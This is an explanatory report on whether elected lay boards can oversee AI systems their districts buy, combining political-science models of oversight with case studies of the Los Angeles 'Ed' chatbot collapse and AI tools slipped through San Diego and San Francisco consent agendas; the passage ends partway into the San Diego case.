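# Can elected lay boards oversee AI systems they depend on vendors to explain?

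## How lay boards make decisions about AI, and what oversight requires

Voters in the United States elect a board for nearly all of the country's roughly 14,000 school districts and a council for nearly every city. These are lay bodies, whose members are not chosen for technical expertise and mostly serve part-time. They hire a chief executive, set a budget and approve contracts, which in recent years have begun to cover artificial intelligence (AI), from chatbots for families to programs that flag struggling students. Often only the vendor, the company that sells or runs the system, can explain how it works and how often it goes wrong. The board still answers for the purchase, as in Los Angeles, where the schools paid $3 million for a chatbot whose maker later filed for bankruptcy.

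The information gap is the difference between what a vendor knows about its system and what a lay board can find out. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) quotes Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying there is "always an asymmetry". Districts have long faced the same gap with textbooks and boilers, but AI makes it harder to close because some faults appear only with particular students in a particular school. The article also describes a middle school teacher who was trying out an AI tool and saw it misread and penalize students still learning English. The students noticed the bias, which a sales demonstration would probably not have shown.

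Sellers of AI for education took in about $2.5 billion in the United States last year, according to the market-research firm Grand View Research, which expects more than $15 billion by 2033. These are estimates of sellers' revenue, not totals of district budgets, so they give only a rough idea of what school boards approve.

### Who the members are and how much time they have

School board members are better educated than the public, so lack of education is not what holds them back. *A survey of America's school board members* (Perera, Valant and Zerbino, 2026) draws on answers from 1,002 members nationwide, collected between October 2024 and January 2025. *Main findings from a survey of America's school board members* (Valant, Perera and Zerbino, 2026) reports that just over half have a graduate degree, compared with 14 percent of American adults. About a third teach or used to teach, about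 58 percent have a full-time job, and 28 percent are retired. The Wallace Foundation's *Who's on Board?* (2025), on a study by the political scientists Hartney and Houston, gives a similar profile, with members whiter and more often college-educated than the nation, even after adjusting for district size. Its figures come from 5,346 members, but only 8.7 percent of the people the researchers emailed replied.

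Board members lack time. For *Local Control in a Time of Change* (2026), Marsh, Schueler and colleagues surveyed 801 California school board members in 2025. Sixty-four percent spent 20 hours a month or less on board work, including 30 percent who spent ten or less. Twelve percent spent 40 hours or more. Nationally, Valant and colleagues found that 30 percent of members in large districts work at least 40 hours a month on board business, compared with 3 percent in small ones. These figures may overstate how much time members typically spend, since those who answer a long survey are probably among the more engaged.

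Those hours have to cover meetings, the reading beforehand, school visits and calls from parents. Members told Perera and colleagues that financial planning and buildings take up most of their time, so a software contract competes with both for attention. The pay does little to free up more time. Until 2026, California law capped it at $60 to $1,500 a month in all but the very largest districts, and many boards paid nothing. The caps now range from $600 to $4,500. One member interviewed by Marsh and colleagues calculated that she earned $4.32 an hour.

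School board members' long service partly makes up for their short hours. Ford and Leggett (2024), in *National School Board Survey*, polled 604 members and found that they had served an average of 7.39 years, long enough to see most software contracts come up for renewal.

Members also depend on the people they supervise. A school board seldom has its own analysts. "The board really has one employee. It's the superintendent," one Californian told Marsh and colleagues, and everyone else in the district reports to the superintendent. Paid administrators, here called staff, choose products and bring the contracts to the board. They also train the board. In California, 87 percent of members had received training or support from their own district or superintendent, about as many as had received it from the state school boards association, while 46 percent had had an outside mentor. State law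 requires training in ethics and school finance but not in judging technology.

In the same survey, 83 percent of members felt very confident about building a good relationship with the superintendent, but only 39 percent felt very confident about evaluating district programs and services. Seventy-eight percent wanted more training in such evaluation. Members also tend to view their own schools generously, which gives them less reason to doubt what staff recommend. Fifty-four percent of members in districts with below-average test scores rated their students' academic performance positively, and Hartney and Houston found that members grade their districts far higher than their constituents do.

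Comparable figures for city councils are scarcer. A council's job is wider than a school board's, covering police, water, zoning and housing, so it has less attention for any one system. Los Angeles and New York pay their council members full-time salaries and give them aides. In most smaller cities, members have other jobs and rely on a city manager much as a school board relies on its superintendent.

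### From the vendor to the vote

A contract usually starts with a sales pitch, before any elected member sees it. Fortune (2023), investigating how schools spent federal pandemic aid, described new marketing technology that made it easier for software companies to get school officials' attention. Clark County, Nevada, whose schools serve Las Vegas, signed contracts worth at least $70 million with 12 education technology companies and consultants in two years. Selling access to officials is now a business too. GovSpend's *K-12 Schools Race to Adopt AI in an Untamed Market*, an advertisement for a company that tracks public purchasing, offers vendors the chance to spot opportunities and "connect with decision-makers," who are mostly staff, before a district has published its request for bids.

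Staff then vet the product. Stateline reports that in most districts the vendor must sign a data processing agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews. These steps protect student records but do not establish whether the product works, which takes a trial. Sumner County, Tennessee, tried an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it. Many districts have not set out such a procedure, and Carol Birks, superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, complained to Stateline that each district has to carry the whole burden separately.

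Next, staff write a short report with a recommendation, attach the contract and put the item on an agenda. Very often this is the consent agenda, a list of items that the board approves in one vote, without discussion, unless a member asks to take one out. Boards have good reason to use it, because they meet only once or twice a month and don't have time to debate every field trip, plumbing repair and payroll. But staff decide what counts as routine, and on paper an AI system looks much like any other software subscription. To pull the item, a member has to notice it and be willing to hold up the meeting over a subject they probably do not understand well. A Republican board member in California told Marsh and colleagues about a pull toward unanimous votes, and said that colleagues often used the phrase "stay in your lane."

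Open-meeting laws complicate oversight. California's Brown Act requires boards to publish agendas in advance and make decisions in public, which is how parents and reporters learn about contracts. It also stops a majority of members from working through a proposal together in private. One member told the same researchers that the Act leaves the board no way of "sharing data with each other" between meetings. Five members who each partly understand a contract therefore cannot easily pool what they know until a public meeting.

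Boards never vote on some of the AI systems their districts use. They commonly let the superintendent sign smaller contracts alone, and teachers can start using free tools without any contract. Instructure, which sells the Canvas learning platform, counted an average of 3,001 digital tools available in each district it studied, more than any board could vote on.

### Whether expert members close the gap

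Voters could, in principle, elect people who know the subject. The best evidence on whether that helps concerns teachers rather than engineers. In *School Boards and Education Production*, Shi and Singleton (2023) studied what changes when a professional educator joins a school board. Simply comparing boards with and without educators would be misleading, because districts with more educators on the board also tend to be larger and to have lower test scores. The economists instead used the random ordering of names on California ballots. After the filing deadline, the state draws a random alphabet, and candidates are listed in that order. The candidate listed first gains votes by luck, an advantage of 10.3 percentage points according to *Putting Teachers on the Ballot*, the economists' own summary in Education Next. When that candidate is an educator, the share of educators on the board rises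 by 2.3 percentage points on average. Because this rise is due to chance, the researchers could attribute what followed to the educators rather than to the kind of district that elects them.

Shi and Singleton used contested races from 1996 to 2015 and identified educators by the short job description each candidate gives on the ballot. Four years after an educator's election, teachers' pay was about 2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The district had about one fewer charter school (a publicly funded school not directly managed by the district), and the share of students in charter schools had fallen by three percentage points. Test scores and graduation rates did not improve. The test score estimates are imprecise, but the economists could rule out a large gain. Educators were also 40 percent more likely than other board members to report an endorsement from a teachers'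 union, and the economists conclude that unions probably exert influence through them.

The random ballot makes this strong evidence about cause, but it is weaker evidence about oversight, since nobody measured whether educators asked vendors better questions, and purchases affect test scores only indirectly. The finding that knowledge of a field came with a stake in it does carry over. A board member from the software industry might be skilled at judging a vendor's accuracy claim, and might also have friends, investments or a next job in the industry. The economists cite several studies of company boards that point the other way, in which directors with experience of the industry raised a firm's value. But a school district's voters do not agree on what success is, as a company's directors and owners more or less do.

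Uncontested elections also prevent voters from choosing board members for their understanding of machine learning. In California, 45 percent of the members who answered Marsh and colleagues had run unopposed.

### Inspection, complaints and the seller's word

Most boards will therefore go on learning about AI from people who know more than they do, some of whom want to sell it. Political scientists studied a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, with Congress as the lay body and federal agencies as the experts. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol" system, the overseer inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for trouble. In a "fire alarm" system, the overseer sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what the agency is doing and complain, and acts when somebody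 does. The paper argues that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take less effort and direct attention to the problems people care about.

The argument for relying on complaints is even stronger for a board whose members have 20 hours a month. But complaints work less well for overseeing AI, because they depend on somebody noticing the fault. A parent knows when the school bus is late, but has no way to know that a program ranked a child as low-risk when it should have flagged her. When a weapon detector at a school door flags a weapon that is not there (a false alarm), a guard searches a bag, finds a laptop, and a student goes home annoyed. When it fails to flag a knife (a miss), nobody complains until someone uses the knife. A board usually buys a detector to avoid misses, but if it waits for complaints, it will hear about the false alarms and not the misses, which it can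 find only through inspection.

Even a board that inspects has to rely on other people's word for most things. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, worked out the conditions under which experts mislead the legislators who delegate to them, so that delegation amounts to abdication, and the conditions under which oversight solves the problem. They reduced the question to its simplest form in a later book, and Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, lays it out step by step. A listener must choose between two options, such as buying a system or not. A speaker, who may know which is better for the listener, says "better" or "worse" and is free to lie. The listener holds three beliefs, each a probability: that the purchase is a good one, that she and the speaker have common interests, and that the speaker knows the answer.

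With no other factors at work, a listener learns from a speaker only if she thinks the speaker may be informed and puts the chance of common interests above one half. How far above one half that chance must be before she should act on the advice depends on her prior view. Suppose the speaker is certain to be informed. A board that expects to gain as much as it loses from the purchase should act on the advice once it thinks common interests more likely than not. A skeptical board, for which the expected loss from a bad purchase is three times the expected gain from a good one, should act on a "better" only if it puts the chance of common interests at three quarters or more. A vendor on commission, who profits from any sale, will say "better" whatever the truth is, so the board learns nothing from the advice.

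Lupia lists three outside forces that can give a listener reason to believe a speaker she does not otherwise trust: verification, meaning a chance that she will learn the truth before she chooses; a penalty for lying; and visible effort that is burdensome enough to show the speaker has something at stake. A vendor that installs its system at its own expense for a semester, under conditions set by the district, provides a good deal of verification and some of that effort.

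The larger the penalty for an overstated claim, the less often a district has to catch one to deter a vendor. Suppose a vendor gains G from an overstated claim if nobody catches it and loses P if somebody does. If q is the chance of being caught, overstating earns (1 − q)G − qP on average, so it is profitable whenever q is less than G/(G + P). If G is $1 million and exposure costs the vendor $0.5 million, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so the district would have to catch two of every three overstated claims to remove the incentive. If exposure costs $4 million, because the contract provides for damages or because other districts hear of it, the threshold drops to one fifth. A district that catches only one overstated claim in ten needs a penalty above $9 million to deter the same vendor.

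Penalties are more practical than audits for a part-time board, because a lawyer can write a refund or damages clause once, while audits take expertise and money every year. But a penalty is worth only what the vendor can pay. If a young company has no cash, P is small no matter what contract it signed, and the board again depends on q.

The arithmetic also treats the claim as fixed, but a seller can adapt it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a listener who sometimes detects lies. The speaker responds by lying more, and as long as detection is unlikely, both sides end up as well off as they would be without it. Only a fairly high chance of detection changes the outcome, so a token audit may achieve nothing. A seller can also be vague. In the model of *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), easier fact-checking leads the speaker to give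 less information, because specific claims are more likely to be checked. A board that wants to check claims therefore has to insist on ones specific enough to be proved false, such as the share of weapons a system finds, and its rate of false alarms, in buildings like the board's own. Sellers must also believe that the board might check. In Rasmusen's 1993 model of lobbying, the lobbyist's honesty depends on the chance that the politician will investigate. Politicians would rather avoid the effort, but a politician who is known never to investigate loses the benefit of that honesty.

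Lupia and McCubbins tested their account in the laboratory. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, after an adviser said "heads" or "tails." Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser gained from the subject's success or failure, and whether the adviser knew the result. In some rounds the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification or a cost of speaking. Lupia concludes that people who lack details can still choose competently across a range of such settings. Advice about a contract is harder to interpret than advice about a coin toss, because a claim like "95 percent accurate" can mean several things, while everybody agrees what "heads" means.

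Californian voters once faced five competing ballot measures on insurance reform, after campaigns that spent more than $80 million. Lupia's exit poll found that poorly informed voters who knew which groups had endorsed what voted much as well-informed voters did. They could do this without mastering insurance law, as long as they had one reliable signal from someone whose interests they understood. A board member reviewing an AI contract is in much the same position.

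### Five conditions of oversight

This theory and the way lay bodies work in practice provide a short test. A lay body oversees an AI system when it has all five of the following.

1. Notice that the system exists. Members know what the system does and whom it affects, early enough to act, and not from a line in a consent agenda or a newspaper story.
2. Information the vendor does not control. Some of the evidence comes from an independent check, meaning a test, audit or review by someone whom the vendor neither pays nor selects.
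3. Comprehension sufficient to decide. Lupia's definition of competence fits here: a person is competent at a choice if she makes the one that she would have made with more information. Members need not know how a neural network learns. They do need to know what the errors are, who bears them and how often they happen.
4. Power to refuse or change. The vote comes while the body can still say no at a bearable cost, or can alter the terms.
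5. Follow-up after the vote. Someone reports back on a fixed date with results, and the body can end the contract if they are bad.

Three kinds of arrangement can supply most of these conditions. Reporting rules set what staff must tell the body and when, which gives members notice before the vote and follow-up after it. Auditing determines who verifies the claims. Advisory arrangements give members someone to help them interpret what they receive, and for the reason the theory gives, it matters whether that adviser stands to gain from the sale. The power to refuse comes from the law and the wording of the contract, and without it a body that meets the other four conditions can only observe.

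### Why an AI policy is not enough

States have mostly responded to AI in schools by asking for policies. More than half have issued guidance, and a few require policies by law. A 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards to adopt a policy on how students and staff use AI for teaching and assignments. Ohio's 2025 budget law, House Bill 96, gave every public school district until July 1, 2026 to adopt an AI policy and required the state education department to write a model that districts could adopt. Elsewhere, boards move at their own pace. GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that Montana's school boards association released "boilerplate" language in the fall of 2025, and that by June 2026 districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to use.

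Such a policy is useful because it tells teachers whether students may use a chatbot for an essay and gives the board an occasion to discuss AI in public, but it mainly governs conduct in classrooms. A board can adopt the state's model word for word and still not know which AI systems its district runs, whether any of them works, or when it will next hear about them. A policy helps with oversight to the extent that it creates duties to provide this information, such as a public list of systems or a yearly report of errors, and staff carry them out. Chicago's schools went some way in this direction. They published a guidebook on AI and, in December 2025, began blocking unapproved AI products on the district's network, so someone at least has to ask before a new tool appears. New York City's schools now require vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, which improves notice but still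 leaves the schools with the vendor's own description.

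## Los Angeles: the school chatbot whose maker collapsed

Los Angeles has the country's second-largest school district, with about 390,000 students and an elected board of seven members. In June 2023 the board approved a five-year, $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, for a chatbot that would answer questions from students and parents. The district launched the chatbot, "Ed," on March 20, 2024, and switched it off 86 days later, after AllHere had furloughed most of its employees. By then the district had paid the company about $3 million. Federal prosecutors have since charged AllHere's founder with fraud, and Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who championed Ed, has resigned. The district has its own lawyers, technology department and inspector general, so its board was better placed than most to check what a vendor told it.

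### How AllHere won the contract

Before Ed, AllHere sold text messaging. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former middle school math teacher, founded the company in 2016. In October 2022 the school board of Miami-Dade County, Florida, awarded it $1.89 million to text students struggling with attendance, schoolwork or their emotions. Carvalho ran the Miami schools from 2008 until he moved to Los Angeles in February 2022. He has said he had nothing to do with the Miami award, although the bidding began before he left.

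Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, report that AllHere may have met Los Angeles officials five months before the board voted. A former employee of the district's central office gave The 74, an education news site, a calendar invitation for an "AllHere Meeting" at headquarters on January 18, 2023. Debra Kerr, an AllHere consultant and close friend of Carvalho's, called the meeting and invited Smith-Griffin and district officials. The officials the reporters name worked in communications, marketing, partnerships and fundraising, not in technology. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place.

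The date matters because the Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) has a rule, the *Cone of Silence*, that bars vendors from contacting any district official about a contract from the day the district asks for bids until it posts the staff report for the board's vote. Vendors may talk to anyone before then, so an early meeting can comply with the rule and still give one bidder a head start, because the staff who write the request already know what that bidder offers. In September 2024 The 74 asked the district for the bids, the evaluation of AllHere and any conflict-of-interest forms. Seventeen months later a paralegal wrote back to ask whether the outlet still wanted the records.

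Carvalho denies any role in choosing AllHere and says the company won through legally required bidding. The board later made its own accusations in a letter dated June 8, 2026, which became public through a records request. According to LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026), the board accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners during the procurement. His lawyers replied that such trips and meetings were public and that the district's general counsel often knew of them.

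In AllHere's bankruptcy, Kerr claimed an unpaid commission of $630,000 on the sale, about a tenth of the contract's value. Lupia's model gives a board reason to ignore advice from someone with such a stake. But to discount her enthusiasm, or that of anyone she had persuaded, the board needed to know about the commission, which came out in the bankruptcy hearings more than a year after the vote.

Competitive bidding is meant to protect a board from this kind of influence, but it depends on the staff who score the bids. In a separate Los Angeles case, Education Week (2026) reports that a district employee named Peng helped evaluate bids from Innive, a technology contractor, while allegedly hiding a financial and personal relationship with a man named Sampath. According to court documents, she signed statements that she had no financial connection to the firm's people, and later approved its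 time sheets. Both have pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the board could not have detected the conflict of interest from the recommendation it received.

### What members could read before the vote

Staff send contracts to the Los Angeles board in bulk. LAUSD's *Regular Meeting Order of Business* (2023), the packet for June 6, 2023, shows how they did this in the month of the AllHere vote. Staff could sign contracts of up to $250,000 and ask the board to ratify them afterwards, but larger ones needed approval first. Staff put both kinds into one agenda item with 50 pages of attachments. The board itself chose at the meeting which items to put on the consent agenda.

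One of the larger contracts was a $13.9 million agreement with the consulting company Accenture to watch the district's computer systems for attacks. Staff described it in two short paragraphs on page 110, one listing the services and the other saying they fitted the district's strategic plan. Below that, they gave the dates, the price, the name of the official who wanted the contract and an equity table in which it scored 4 points out of 12. Staff wrote that the contract was "formally competed" but did not say how many companies had bid, how Accenture had performed elsewhere or who had checked.

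A smaller entry was more like Ed. A company called Vive Concierge would receive $250,000, the most that staff could commit without asking the board first, to run a pilot platform where parents would upload their children's vaccination records. The contract had started on April 10, eight weeks before it came to the board. Staff explained how the platform would raise vaccination rates but not where the records would go or how the company would protect them.

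If staff presented AllHere in the same form, members learned its name, price and purpose, but they would have needed to know four more things.

The first was whether the company could survive for five years. AllHere, a private company, had raised $12 million in venture capital, but prosecutors now allege that Smith-Griffin defrauded investors of nearly $10 million, so even people with their own money at stake may have misjudged it. A school board is unlikely to do better by reading the accounts itself. It could instead require a performance bond, as public bodies routinely do for buildings, under which an insurer pays if the contractor fails. The insurer would have to examine the company before agreeing, and the district would be covered if the insurer misjudged it.

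Keierleber and Moore describe AllHere as a firm with little or no background in AI, and its Miami contract was only eight months old. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the Los Angeles district's launch materials put AllHere's chatbot technology in about 9,100 schools in 36 states. Even if that figure was accurate, it described earlier, simpler products. Ed was a custom system that would draw on the records of every student in a very large district, so the number of schools using those products is poor evidence that AllHere could build it.

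Members also needed to know whether the product worked, but nobody could test it because it did not exist yet. Districts can try finished software in one classroom, as Sumner County did, but when they commission software they can only vote in two stages, first to pay for a prototype and again before families use it.

The last was how AllHere would handle student data. The district had privacy rules for vendors, and a board member who asked would presumably have heard that AllHere had to follow them. Whether AllHere did follow them became the most serious dispute of the affair.

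### From launch to shutdown

Carvalho announced the chatbot in August 2023 as the way for each student to access an "Individual Acceleration Plan," modeled on schools' plans for children with disabilities. He had introduced the idea as early as December 2022, before the date on Kerr's invitation (Education Week, 2023).

By the launch, Carvalho's claims for Ed had grown. An article carried by PACE, a California education policy research center, quotes him as saying, "We know it will succeed." With the governor and the mayor present, he said that Ed was available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools and would reach the whole district by the fall. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described Ed's two parts as a chatbot in the form of a smiling sun and an online portal that tried to gather a student's records, assignments and grades in one place. Through the spring, Carvalho and Smith-Griffin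 promoted Ed together at education technology conferences. That March, according to WLRN (2026), a Miami public radio station, AllHere also began a contract with a communications firm run by Carvalho's former spokesperson in Miami.

Hardly anyone seems to have used Ed. The district's spokesperson refused to say how many students and parents had tried it or how well it performed. Officials later said the pilot involved a sample of students and parents at each of a small number of schools. Dan Chang, a math teacher who was running for the school board, said that Ed mostly gave parents general information they could find elsewhere on the district's website (Chapman, 2024, *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool "Ed"*). The board could have learned in April how many people were using Ed by asking for a weekly count.

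The district had designed Ed so that people would monitor its conversations and step in when a student needed help, and it relied on AllHere's staff to do this. After AllHere furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees, nobody was left to monitor the conversations, so the district disabled the chatbot and said it would return only with a "human-in-the-loop."

The district was slow to tell the public that it had shut off Ed. In late June, a spokesperson said the district would continue to provide the chatbot, though the district now says it had already unplugged it by then. On July 3, the Los Angeles Times reported that Ed had been off since June 14. The 74 asked for documents confirming the date and got no reply. On June 18, the board passed a resolution for another AI-powered portal, this one for school budgets and student achievement. It is unclear whether board members knew then that Ed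 was already off. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, one of the resolution's two sponsors, later told Chapman that the district could apply lessons from its dealings with AI vendors.

### The engineer's allegations

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports the allegations he made after the company collapsed.

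When a parent types a question into a chatbot like Ed, the program combines it with records from the school's databases and instructions about tone and behavior. It sends this longer text, called a prompt, over the internet to a computer, often another company's, that runs the language model that writes the reply. The program then shows the parent the reply but not the prompt.

Whiteley said Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when the question did not require it, and included every student in the household even if a parent asked about only one child. He said AllHere also shared student data with other companies unnecessarily. Seven of every eight requests, he said, went to servers outside the United States, in countries including Japan, Sweden and Canada, in breach of the district's privacy rules. Copying and sharing the data more widely gave hackers more places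 to find it.

None of this would show on the screen. The mother would get the same class schedule, just as quickly, whether the program had sent one child's records or ten. A board member could have used Ed every day and checked every answer without finding anything wrong. Parents could not have warned the board, because they saw no more than it did. Only someone with access to the source code, or to logs of what the servers sent and where, could have found the problem.

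Asking AllHere or the staff might not have helped, because a true answer could still mislead. According to the district's launch materials, Ed used only locally stored information to answer students' questions. That could be true of where Ed got its facts even if the prompts containing those facts went abroad. A board member would have had to ask what each request contained and which computers received it.

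Some of Whiteley's claims are better supported than others. He gave The 74 source code showing that AllHere had processed student information on foreign servers. His other claims depend more on his word, and he had reasons to resent AllHere, which had laid him off and, by his account, treated him abusively. No public body has confirmed or rejected any of his claims. He warned that student data was at risk but did not report that anyone had stolen it.

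Whiteley said he had already warned AllHere's executives, the district, its inspector general and state education officials, and that none of the public bodies had answered. The inspector general's staff interviewed him on July 2, 2024, a day after The 74 published his account. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the person best able to pull the fire alarm did so, but officials responded only after a news report.

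### Bankruptcy, charges and a resignation

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and Kerr was its largest creditor. In November federal agents arrested Smith-Griffin, and prosecutors charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She pleaded not guilty. The court in Manhattan postponed conferences three times during 2025 while the two sides discussed how to resolve the case, and as of March 2026 the file showed nothing after September 2025. The charges concern what she told investors. The indictment does not address the questions about student data (EdWeek Market Brief, 2024).

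On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office and Kerr's house in Florida. Two days later the board voted unanimously to put him on leave, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation*, and Andrés Chait, the head of school operations, took over. The warrants were still sealed in March. Education Week (2026) reports that law enforcement sources have linked the investigation at least in part to Carvalho's dealings over the chatbot, and that at least one person involved in AllHere's transactions is cooperating with prosecutors.

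The board's letter of June 8 covered much more than AllHere. It listed more than a dozen alleged violations, including that Carvalho had left some two dozen payments, trips and gifts between 2022 and 2024 off the financial disclosure form that California officials file each year. EdSource (2026), an education news site, reported that the letter raised the possibility of dismissal "for cause." The grounds mattered because his contract guaranteed at least a year's payout, on a salary of $440,000, if the board dismissed him without cause.

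Carvalho resigned on June 21, days before the board planned to vote on firing him. He denies wrongdoing. His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job" and said he had never intentionally concealed income or gifts. Prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, and LAist mentioned charges only against Smith-Griffin in its August account of the letters.

His lawyers also argued that the board had had plenty of time to raise any concerns. They wrote that many of the payments were years old and that some of the events were public, including awards ceremonies at Dodger Stadium that board members attended. The accusations, whether or not they have merit, concern a form that he had to file every year and that any board member could have read. The board voted unanimously to renew his contract in September 2025, and it wrote its letter more than three months after the FBI's searches.

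### What the investigations have published

Four sets of investigators have looked at the affair, or promised to, and they have published little about the chatbot.

In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts to establish what had gone wrong and how to improve the bidding, and he expected it to finish in about three months. In March 2026 Education Week (2026) found that there had been no public announcement about it since. The board renewed his contract about eleven months after the task force was due to finish. The task force's design was also flawed, because Carvalho had promoted Ed and was to appoint the people who would judge it.

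The district's inspector general, whose office investigates fraud and waste and reports to the board, opened an inquiry that summer. Keierleber and Moore checked the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 and found no mention of AllHere. The office found almost $2.5 million of waste in 2024, when it took on 62 new cases, and none in 2025, when it took on 38. The inspector general, Sue Stengel, left at the end of that year. The office does publish detailed work on contractors. LAUSD's *Recent OIG Reports* lists 2025 audits of a school supply company and of Zum Services, along with a review of the district's fuel cards. Those audits mostly check bills and costs. An audit of AllHere's invoices would show whether the district got the software it paid for, but not what the software did with children's records.

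Federal investigators have produced the indictment of Smith-Griffin, which contains allegations, not findings, and nothing public about the searches.

The district released an investigation report in early August 2026. Carvalho's lawyers say it found no evidence that he violated federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. Their summary concerns his conduct and does not settle whether Whiteley was right about the data or why the staff preferred AllHere to its competitors. More than three years after the vote, the public still has no independent answer to either question.

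### The iPad project of 2013

Los Angeles had been through something similar. In 2013, under an earlier superintendent, the district announced that it would give each of its 650,000 students an iPad, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). The rollout was slow, teachers got little training and few classrooms used the tablets much. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and closed the case without charges.

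In both projects the district promised a single product for every student before showing that it worked in a few schools, and in both the FBI investigated how the contract was awarded. After 2013 the board needed its own inquiry to learn whether the purchase was sound and how staff should handle the next one, because a criminal investigation that ends without charges reveals little about either.

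Some of the failures were easier to see than others. Anyone who visited a school could see iPads sitting unused, and a board with usage figures could have found low use of Ed almost as easily. The alleged data faults were unlike anything a visitor could have noticed in the iPad project, and a board that had learned to ask only about cost, training and uptake would have missed them.

### Limits on screens and AI in 2026

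In April 2026, with Carvalho on leave, the board voted to cut back the use of screens in class and set a maximum for each grade. Peetz Stephens and colleagues describe the vote as a response to parents' concerns. Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and educators in the district with 2,000 members, had also called for an audit of every education technology contract signed under Carvalho, arguing that nobody had independent research showing that the products worked.

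In this vote, the board acted on information that no vendor controlled, though it had not gathered the information itself. Parents can see how long their children spend on laptops, and they vote in board elections. Board members can also understand a limit in minutes, and schools can follow it, without knowing anything about software. The vote does not show that the board had become better at judging what a program does.

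The restriction on AI came about differently. At the start of September 2026, officials announced that software was now blocking all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets the district gives students. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the news surprised the board. The district had only just convened a new committee on AI, and *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) had told families how they could take part. Staff had thus settled the matter for the time being before the committee could advise on it or the board could vote.

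Los Angeles had restricted AI before. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, notes that the district banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and that Carvalho was considering looser rules by August 2023, the month he announced Ed. Each change in the district's policy followed the views of the administration at the time. New York City's schools announced their own moratorium in the same week of September 2026 as Los Angeles.

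Lay overseers can at least check a block, because a member can borrow a student's laptop and try to open a chatbot. The check is less useful when AI arrives inside a product that the schools already rely on. In November 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that Google would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that the district was reviewing the announcement.

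A week later the district said it would survey parents, students and staff to help it decide how to use AI (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). The survey will show the board what people want, but not whether a tool teaches anything or where it sends its prompts.

### Los Angeles against the five conditions

In June 2023 the board fully met two of the five conditions. It had notice, because it voted on the contract before it took effect, and it had the legal power to refuse.

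Board members did not need to be engineers to meet the third condition, comprehension. The central allegation is that each question sends the records of every child in the family to a computer that is usually in another country. Any member could have understood that and decided whether to accept it, but the board had nobody to find it out. Whiteley said that the district had not carried out sufficient audits. A reviewer hired by the district, with a contractual right to read the code and server logs before launch, would probably have seen where the prompts went, and would have cost very little compared with a $6.2 million contract. The June 6 agenda also had a regular place for the board's Independent Analysis Unit, whose analysts could have summarized such a review in a page that members would read.

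The district's power to refuse shrank quickly once the contract began. When the chatbot shut down, the district was less than a year into a five-year term and had already paid 48 percent of the price. Some of that early spending was unavoidable, because custom software costs most at the beginning. The contract gave the district ownership of the chatbot and a 2 percent royalty if AllHere sold it to other districts, but the royalty was worth nothing once AllHere failed, and Whiteley considered the chatbot too broken to revive. Penalties would not have helped either. Miami-Dade, which had paid AllHere about $1.6 million according to Government Technology, moved to bar the company from its business for three years in November 2024, two months after AllHere went bankrupt. With a vendor this fragile, a district's leverage is the money it has not yet paid, and Los Angeles could have held back a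 larger share until the product had been independently tested.

Follow-up was the weakest of the five. The district published no usage figures on a fixed date, no one answered Whiteley's warning until he spoke to a reporter, and the task force's deadline passed without a public report. The inspector general's annual reports gave the board two regular occasions to ask in public what had happened to the AllHere inquiry, a question that required no technical knowledge.

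## San Diego and San Francisco: AI contracts on the consent agenda

The Los Angeles board knew it was buying a chatbot, but the San Diego school board did not know that a contract it approved in the summer of 2023 with the textbook publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt included a program that suggests grades for students' essays. Members learned of it from the press a year later. In early 2026, staff in San Francisco put an order for ChatGPT accounts for 12,000 people on the consent agenda with the price blacked out. Board members noticed, and the district withdrew the item.

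### San Diego: a grader inside a curriculum contract

Voice of San Diego (2024), a local news site, found the contract in board documents after officials had declined to tell another outlet, CalMatters, what they paid. For about $83,000, the publisher was to put the district's high school English curriculum on its online platform, hold dozens of training sessions over three years and give teachers access to Writable, a writing program it owns. Staff placed the contract on the consent agenda with more than 70 other items, and the board passed them all unanimously in one vote. The documents mentioned Writable once and did not mention AI.

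Reading the agenda more carefully would not have helped. Shana Hazan, the board's president in 2024, told the site that she reads every item on every consent agenda and had not realized this contract involved AI. Richard Barrera, another member, had not known either, and was not confident he would have voted for the contract without a discussion and some community input first.

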